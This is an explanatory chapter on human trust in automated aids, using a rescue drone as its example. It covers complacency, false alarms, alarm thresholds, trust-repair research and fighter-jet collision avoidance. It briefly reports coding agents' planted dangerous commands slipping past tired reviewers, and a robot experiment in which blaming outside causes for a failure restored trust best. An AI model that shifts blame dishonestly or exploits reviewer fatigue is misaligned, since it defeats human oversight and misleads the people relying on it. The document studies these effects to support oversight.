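The AI may not have caused all of this fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who advises caution about blaming AI alone. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the study has no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed, although the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age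 and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

Even if AI was the cause, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have lost much of their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when using AI. If they are right, the problem is closer to complacency that continues when doctors work without the machine, and getting doctors to search actively again may help more than retraining.

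*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a different study of AI-assisted colonoscopy, finds a "reassuring signal" that doctors may learn from the software rather than lose skill. A machine that marks what a person missed could well teach them to see it next time. The effect may depend on whether doctors look for growths themselves before the software marks them.

In the Polish figures, whether the AI appears to improve detection depends on the baseline. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, compared with 22.4% without it. Before the AI arrived, they had found them in 28.4%, though the difference between that and the 25.3% could be due to chance. A rescue service should therefore measure how well its coordinators read heat images before it introduces the drone.

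### Why telling people to stay alert fails

The maker of the Royal Majesty's autopilot warned in its manual that a navigator could lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested automating the supervision next. The warning was correct, but the ship still ran aground.

Reminding people to stay alert doesn't change what they learn from their work. If the service reminds the coordinator and she then makes a hundred checks that find nothing, she will probably learn more from the checks than from the reminder. The reminder also doesn't give her more time. If she is talking a party down a cliff, she can't study the drone's reports without neglecting the party.

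Alertness also can't make up for missing evidence. The Patriot crew were watching their screen closely, but the codes they needed had not been loaded, and they had no independent way to find out what the object was.

Reminders can work briefly. In the study by Bo and colleagues described earlier, a reminder to verify advice improved people's decisions on logic questions, but each person saw it only four times. To make the effect last, a service has to change the work itself.

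### Remedies and their costs

One approach is to have the coordinator examine the heat image and record "person" or "no person" before she sees what the software found. This keeps the software's answer from influencing her first reading of the image and gives her practice at reading images. She might still defer to the software afterwards, since some of Horowitz and Kahn's participants relied too much on the algorithm even though they had given their own answer first. Recording an answer could also make her stick to it when it is wrong. To limit the time this takes, the service could use the method for one image in ten, chosen at random, and for all images taken in fog.

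The seeded errors that test a coordinator in exercises can also train her. They counter the effect of a long run of success and address a gap that the British inquiry found in the Patriot crews' training. The Pakistani doctors' course shows that teaching people to be critical isn't enough by itself. Practice on realistic errors may work better, especially if trainees learn at once which ones they missed. But the exercises take coordinators away from other work, and too many errors could make them distrust a good machine. Coordinators may also learn to spot only the kinds of error the organisers think of.

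The service can also hold people accountable for accuracy. On the Royal Majesty, the master asked the second officer whether he had seen the buoy, and the officer said yes although he had not. If the service asks coordinators only whether they checked a report, many will say yes whether or not they did. It should instead score their decisions on exercise cases where the organisers know the answer. The score should count needless checks as well as missed errors, because someone who is blamed only for misses will check everything.

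Limits on approvals per hour address the problem of volume. In Anthropic's test of coding agents, testers refused fewer of the planted dangerous commands once they had handled many requests. Suppose a proper review of a report takes 4 minutes and the coordinator has half of each hour free. She can review seven reports an hour. If the drone sends 12, the other five sectors stay on the list as unsearched, or a second person reviews them. The limit causes delay, which will be greatest on busy nights, when the service most needs speed. It also doesn't make her review carefully, because she could still approve all seven reports in one minute. A limit works best with standing rules that reduce the number of reports needing a decision.

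Some direct evidence supports warnings tied to the particular case. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The rating and light came from the average of three language models from different families.

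Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the general accuracy figure or the traffic light made the difference. The light also depends on other models detecting the mistake. If they all miss the same mistake, the light will be green when the advice is wrong, and doctors who have come to trust it may look less carefully than before. The service would then also have to watch for over-reliance on the light.

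None of these measures fully protects skill. The Polish doctors did almost half of their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the drop, regular work without the machine was not enough to prevent it. People may also need feedback on what they missed, which exercises can provide but real searches rarely do.

### Warning signs a supervisor can log

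A supervisor can often find signs of over-reliance in ordinary records before an accident happens. Most of these signs can also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | What to log | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews get shorter | Median time per report, with fog and clear air kept separate | She has become faster with practice |
| Overrides stop while errors continue | Her corrections, alongside errors found later or planted in exercises | The remaining errors are ones she has no means of seeing |
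| Evidence goes unopened | Share of flags for which she opened the heat image | The map now shows what she needs |
| Checks use the machine's own data | Where the evidence for each check came from | No other source was available |
| Approvals come in long runs | Approvals per hour, and how late in the shift | Many easy reports arrived together |
| Alarms are off or set too low | Alarm settings at the start of each shift | An earlier task needed the setting |
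| Unaided performance falls | Scores on images with the software switched off | The images were harder |
| A known fault stays open | Date of the first report and date of the repair | The fault doesn't matter in current use |

Arithmetic can show when a lack of overrides is suspicious. If the drone is wrong in 15% of its reports in fog and a check catches 80% of errors, a coordinator who checks every such report should override about 12 in 100. The chance that she would override none of 25 reports is about 4%. If that happens, the supervisor should find out whether the drone has improved, the fog was unusually thin, or the coordinator has stopped checking.

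The quickest way to find out is to give her an exercise with planted errors under realistic time pressure. If she catches them in half the time she used to take, she has become more skilled and the supervisor can leave her alone. If she misses them, the supervisor can check the log of opened images to see whether she looked.

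## Disuse: when people rely on it too little, and how trust recovers

A supervisor who checks the drone's log for over-reliance may instead find alerts that nobody followed up. Ignoring those alerts is disuse if following them up would have been worth the time. Disuse often begins with false alarms, and even a good detector can produce many of them.

### Why a good detector raises so many false alarms

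Suppose a drone searches 1,000 sectors, 10 of which hold a person. Its detector raises an alert for 95% of the sectors with a person and 5% of the empty ones. These figures are illustrative, and the detector is not the one in the earlier trials.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the sector | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Nobody in the sector | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

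The detector is right about 95% of the sectors, but only 9.5 of its 59 alerts, or about 16%, are real. Empty sectors outnumber occupied ones by 99 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms produces far more false alerts than real ones. If the alerts are independent, there is about a one in six chance that the coordinator's first ten are all false.

Suppose a party on foot finds 80% of the people it looks for, and a missed person counts as a loss of 500 minutes. Under the earlier rule for checking reports, an alert with a 16% chance of being real is worth up to 0.16 × 0.8 × 500 = 64 minutes of the party's time. Ignoring such an alert when it would take less time than that to check is a mistake, even if it is tempting after the tenth false alarm from a warm rock. If the climb would take two hours, leaving the alert may be sensible and doesn't count as disuse.

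People often learn to ignore an alarm that has often been false, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), cites a 1995 study in which publicising an alarm's trustworthiness reduced the effect. A rescue service could likewise tell its coordinators that one alert in six is real and that long runs of false ones are normal.

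False alarms may also damage trust more than missed detections do. Dreslin and Baweja, in *Shoulda, Coulda, Woulda*, cite a 2004 study that found this. In a mountain search, one reason could be that a party that climbs to a reported detection and finds only a rock knows the alarm was false, while a miss may never be discovered.

### Moving the alarm threshold

A detector of this kind gives each image a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold cuts false alarms but makes the detector miss more people. The table shows this trade-off for the same detector, using the standard assumption that scores for occupied and empty sectors follow two bell curves of equal width. The loss is 5 minutes for each alert followed up and 500 minutes for each person nobody finds.

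| False alarm rate | People detected | Alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Loss in minutes if she follows every alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 109 | 9% | 1,620 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 | 16% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 83% | 18 | 46% | 1,770 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 7 | 85% | 2,710 |

If the coordinator follows every alert, the 5% setting is the best of the four. But if false alarms lead her to ignore half of the alerts at random, the loss at that setting rises to about 3,250 minutes, and she would do much better with the 1% setting if she followed all of its alerts. The 1% setting, fully followed, becomes the better choice once the 5% setting makes her ignore more than about 8% of alerts. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 analysis by Sorkin and Woods, which similarly concluded that the best threshold for the machine alone isn't always the best for the team.

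The service can make this choice less stark by showing two kinds of alert, strong and weak. On these figures, 18 alerts pass the stricter threshold and count as strong, and nearly half of them are real. About 3% of the other 41 are real, which is still above the 1.25% at which a five-minute check is worthwhile. The coordinator can send a party to a strong alert at once and keep the weak ones on a list until a party is nearby.

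### What people do after seeing a machine fail

Much of the early evidence on disuse comes from experiments in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier. Dzindolet and colleagues describe studies in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each. A program called a contrast detector also classified each slide as showing a soldier or not.

In one study, students saw the program's answer before giving their own. They made errors on 27% of the slides where the program was wrong and 13% of those where it was right, so misuse was more common than disuse. In other studies, students gave their own answer before seeing the program's. At the end, they chose whether a reward would depend on their own answers or the program's on ten randomly picked slides. Even among those who had learned that the program was far more accurate, 81% chose their own answers.

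The order of the answers may explain why the two results differ, but one is also a count of errors on single slides, while the other is a choice about who should do the whole job. The result is still a reason for caution about the remedy for over-reliance suggested in the last section, which was to have the coordinator record her own reading of each heat image first. Committing to her own answer might make her too reluctant to change it.

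Dzindolet and co-authors reported three more experiments with the same task in 2003, in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students initially assumed that the program was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable version, unless someone had explained why it might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

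*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) compared people's reactions to mistakes by a statistical model and by a human. In the first of five studies, 361 participants predicted how well business students had done on their course, using details from the students' applications. Some first saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, some saw the results of their own, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten new students.

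The model was more accurate than people in all five studies. People's average errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when forecasting students' success, and 90–97% larger when ranking American states by airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, and this was also true of most of those who had watched it beat a human. In the first study, seeing its results lowered average confidence in the model from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own results lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a drop that could be due to chance.

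A forecast of a student's rank is almost never exactly right, so participants saw the model miss repeatedly. It came within the five percentile points needed for a bonus less than a fifth of the time, though the participants did worse. A detector whose alerts are mostly false looks similarly unreliable. In both cases, people seem to compare the machine with perfection, when it would be more useful to compare it with whatever would replace it.

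### Aversion, appreciation and the newer evidence

In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported experiments in which people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. They called this "algorithm appreciation". The earlier findings therefore don't mean that people dislike algorithms in general.

The two results can both be true, because people in the experiments on algorithm appreciation generally hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the first study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants who had seen no forecasts also had more confidence in the model than in themselves. People seem to expect a lot of a machine at first, which makes its first visible mistakes especially damaging to trust.

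It is harder to say whether misuse or disuse is more common now. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies published between 2021 and 2024. Only one, by Klingbeil and co-authors, deliberately introduced AI errors. Participants' stated trust fell modestly, their reliance fell by less, and they kept relying on the AI too much. That is the reverse of what the students did with the contrast detector, but it is one experiment. The quiz teams described earlier wrongly rejected AI answers slightly more often than they wrongly accepted them, while the paid programmers let most of the planted dangerous commands through.

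Nobody has a general count of how often people rely on machines too much or too little, and such a count may not be useful. Over-reliance is probably more common with fluent advice whose mistakes users seldom discover. Disuse is likely to remain common with alarms, because people find out about nearly every false one.

### A model of losing and regaining trust

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, treat trust as a running tally of good and bad experience. If a is the good experience and b the bad, the expected level of trust is

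trust = a ÷ (a + b)

This is the average of a Beta distribution, a curve that gives the probability of each value between 0 and 1. Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. For most people in the data, a failure added more than a success did.

Suppose the coordinator starts with a = 9 and b = 1, each success adds 1 to a, and each failure adds 5 to b.

| Event | a | b | Trust |
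|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 9 | 1 | 0.90 |
| One failure | 9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 9 successes | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 36 more successes | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
| A second failure | 54 | 11 | 0.83 |
| 45 more successes | 99 | 11 | 0.90 |

One failure removes a third of her trust, and restoring it takes 45 successes. Half of the lost trust comes back in the first nine. The second failure lowers her trust much less, because she has more experience by then, but repairing the loss also takes 45 successes.

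This recovery doesn't happen if she leaves the drone in the van. Her tally stays at 9 and 6, and her trust stays at 0.60, even if the maker has fixed the fault. The service therefore has to give her a low-risk way to see the drone work again, such as an exercise.

Trust in a machine that succeeds with probability r eventually settles at r ÷ (r + 5(1 − r)), so a machine that is right 90% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.64. This level also depends on what the coordinator counts as a success. If she counts all 1,000 sectors in the false-alarm example, the detector is right 95% of the time and her trust settles at 0.79. If she counts only the alerts, it is right 16% of the time and her trust settles at about 0.04. If she took 0.04 as the chance that an alert was real, she would refuse any follow-up longer than about 15 minutes, although up to 64 minutes would be worthwhile.

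Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task with four drones. On a scale from 0 to 1, its typical error in predicting their stated trust was 0.072, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Its predictions drew on people's own ratings from the first ten trials and then from every tenth one. When it received a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang also ran the older models without the data on people's behaviour that those models normally use.

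The model did not fit everyone. Some people's trust rose and fell in ways that the drones' performance didn't explain, and four people reported very low trust almost throughout. More successes may do little for someone whose trust stays that low, and the service would have to ask what they object to.

The formula's prediction of permanent undertrust is also open to doubt. Dreslin and Baweja describe an experiment by Yu and co-authors in which 30 people inspected drinking glasses with a machine's help. The participants' trust began below the machine's accuracy and gradually approached it.

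The model assumes that the machine's ability stays constant and that people learn at once whether it succeeded. The first assumption fails when an update changes the drone's behaviour. The second fails for "clear" reports, because the coordinator may never learn which of them were right. The model suits alerts better, since a party's visit usually shows within hours whether the alert was right.

### Apologies, explanations and promises

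Most research on repairing trust studies what a machine should tell people after a failure. Esterwood and Robert (2022) list four usual forms: apologies, denials, explanations and promises. They later pooled 22 experiments, with 3,763 participants in total, that compared such messages with no repair. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful".

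Single experiments can look more encouraging. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can "AI" Repair Trust?*, found that an apology and an explanation from a chatbot each increased trust compared with no repair, while asking the user questions did not. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people built Lego cars with instructions from an AI assistant. They trusted it more when it admitted its mistakes, and early admissions tended to work better. An early admission helps a search team regardless of its effect on trust, because a party can still go back to the gully.

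Verbal repairs become less effective with repetition. In another study by Esterwood and Robert, trust did not fully recover after three mistakes, even though the robot attempted a repair after each one, according to a University of Michigan account. UMSI, the university's School of Information, also reports Esterwood's warning that a robot that has since improved may never get the chance to prove it. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which a robot lost more trust by breaking a promise than by failing again after a simpler repair. A drone's maker should therefore not promise that a miss "won't happen again", since any detector can miss again.

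Messages can also improve people's feelings about a machine more than their opinion of its competence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found this when a robot apologised expressively after errors on construction-style tasks. After as few as two errors, people became less willing to give the robot more work. The paper suggests that repeated errors should automatically trigger verification, a request for human confirmation or a safer fallback.

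Whether an explanation restores trust also depends on why the partner failed. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), explaining an error repaired every measured aspect of trustworthiness. When the partner had let people down by choice, an explanation restored only their belief in its ability, not in its benevolence or integrity. Likewise, if the drone's priorities differ from the coordinator's, an explanation is no substitute for the power, discussed earlier, to change the drone's priorities.

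### Fixing the machine or narrowing its task

An apology does not change the drone's chance of failing on its next flight, but the service has two methods that do change what the coordinator is relying on.

| Method | What the coordinator receives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | An admission of the mistake | Tells her nothing about the next flight |
| Promise | A commitment to do better | Costs further trust if the drone fails again |
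| Explanation | The cause, and ideally when it could recur | Can raise trust while the fault remains |
| Visible fix | The repair, with test results from before and after | Takes time and many test cases |
| Narrower task | A drone that does only what it does well | Leaves more work for the ground parties |

A visible fix needs evidence as well as an announcement. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) gives an example of a long explanation in which a robot says that a smudge on its cameras caused an error and that a staff member has cleaned the lens. This is the right kind of message if the smudge did cause the error. The service can check this by running the detector on images taken before and after the cleaning. If the fault were in the software, the service would need a new trial of the length worked out earlier.

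Narrowing the task is often quicker. Under the earlier rule that the drone may not mark foggy sectors as searched, the coordinator can rely on it in clear air while still distrusting it in fog. Her trust becomes more specific, and the drone builds up a record of successes in clear air. Little direct evidence compares this method with verbal repair, but it protects the walker even if it doesn't improve the coordinator's trust.

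Trust repair is wrong when the loss of trust was justified. In the earlier trial, 15% of the drone's "clear" reports in fog were wrong, so a coordinator who stops believing them is using sound judgement. A message that restored her trust without changing the drone would lead her to misuse it.

The explanation that best restores trust may be the least honest one. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's instructions on a navigation task. Blaming outside causes repaired trust best, and admitting a failure of integrity repaired it least. A drone's maker has an obvious interest in blaming the weather. If the same message would have restored trust just as well with the fault still there, it isn't a reason to trust the drone again, and the service should wait for test results.

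### How distrust spreads through a team

A coordinator can lose trust in a drone she has never flown because a colleague tells her it performed badly one night. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the tally model to include such second-hand experience. They had 15 pairs of people look for threats with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, rated it and passed the rating on to their partner, who then updated their own rating of that drone.

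In the model, a colleague's lower rating adds to b in proportion to both the gap between the two ratings and the listener's trust in the colleague. Suppose the coordinator's tally is 9 and 1, so her trust in the drone is 0.90. Her deputy rates the drone at 0.40, and she trusts the deputy at 0.80. If the model's multiplier for bad news is 5, also an illustrative value, b rises by 5 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 2, and her trust falls to 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75. The conversation does half as much damage as a failure she sees herself.

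Including second-hand experience reduced the model's typical error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one. But a model with more adjustable values usually fits the same data better, and the researchers didn't test this one on new people. The experiment also required partners to exchange ratings, so it doesn't measure how much colleagues influence one another when they can choose whether to talk. The basic finding is still plausible, because people had no other information about how their partner's drone had done in that session.

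The larger danger in a rescue service is counting one failure several times. If four colleagues each describe the same walker the drone missed, the coordinator may react as though it had failed four times. Praise can spread the same way, so a drone may gain a good reputation from one dramatic rescue. The service can limit both effects by circulating the log entry instead of opinions. The entry should give the date, the weather, what the drone reported, and how many other reports it made in those conditions. A colleague's warning may still express a suspicion that the log doesn't record, and a separate distrust score can help reveal it.

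### How pilots came to accept automatic collision avoidance

The US Air Force introduced the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on its F-16s in 2014, although fighter pilots had good reason to resist a machine that takes control of their aircraft near the ground. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot.

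Imminent crashes are extremely rare, so false alarms are even more likely to outnumber correct ones here than in a mountain search. A system that stepped in whenever an aircraft flew low and fast would nearly always be wrong, because fighter pilots do this on purpose. The engineers therefore put doing no harm first, not interfering with the mission second, and preventing collisions third. The system waits until almost the last moment, when a pilot who meant to pull up would normally have done so already. This keeps nuisance activations rare, but it leaves no time to ask for the pilot's approval, so the system has to act by itself.

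Pilots also heard about the people it had saved. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 dived towards the ground until the system pulled it up. Cockpit video of the recovery later became public. For a 2017 study, Nhut Ho and co-authors interviewed F-16 pilots. They found that the pilots generally trusted the system but kept a healthy scepticism, and that its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, contributed to their trust.

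Pilots can also override the system, which might help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), by the same researchers as the 2015 experiments, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Adjusting a forecast at a desk is very different from overriding a pull-up at low altitude, so this evidence is only indirect. Rare nuisance activations, known saves and the power to override also arrived together, and nobody has separated their effects.

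A rescue service can't copy all of this. Its drone has to raise an alert on weak evidence, because a faint heat trace may be the only sign of the walker, so most of its alerts will still be false. The service can tell coordinators about the people the drone has found, as long as it also gives the number of false alerts and misses. It can let a coordinator dismiss an alert whenever she has a better use for her search parties, provided the sector stays listed as unsearched.
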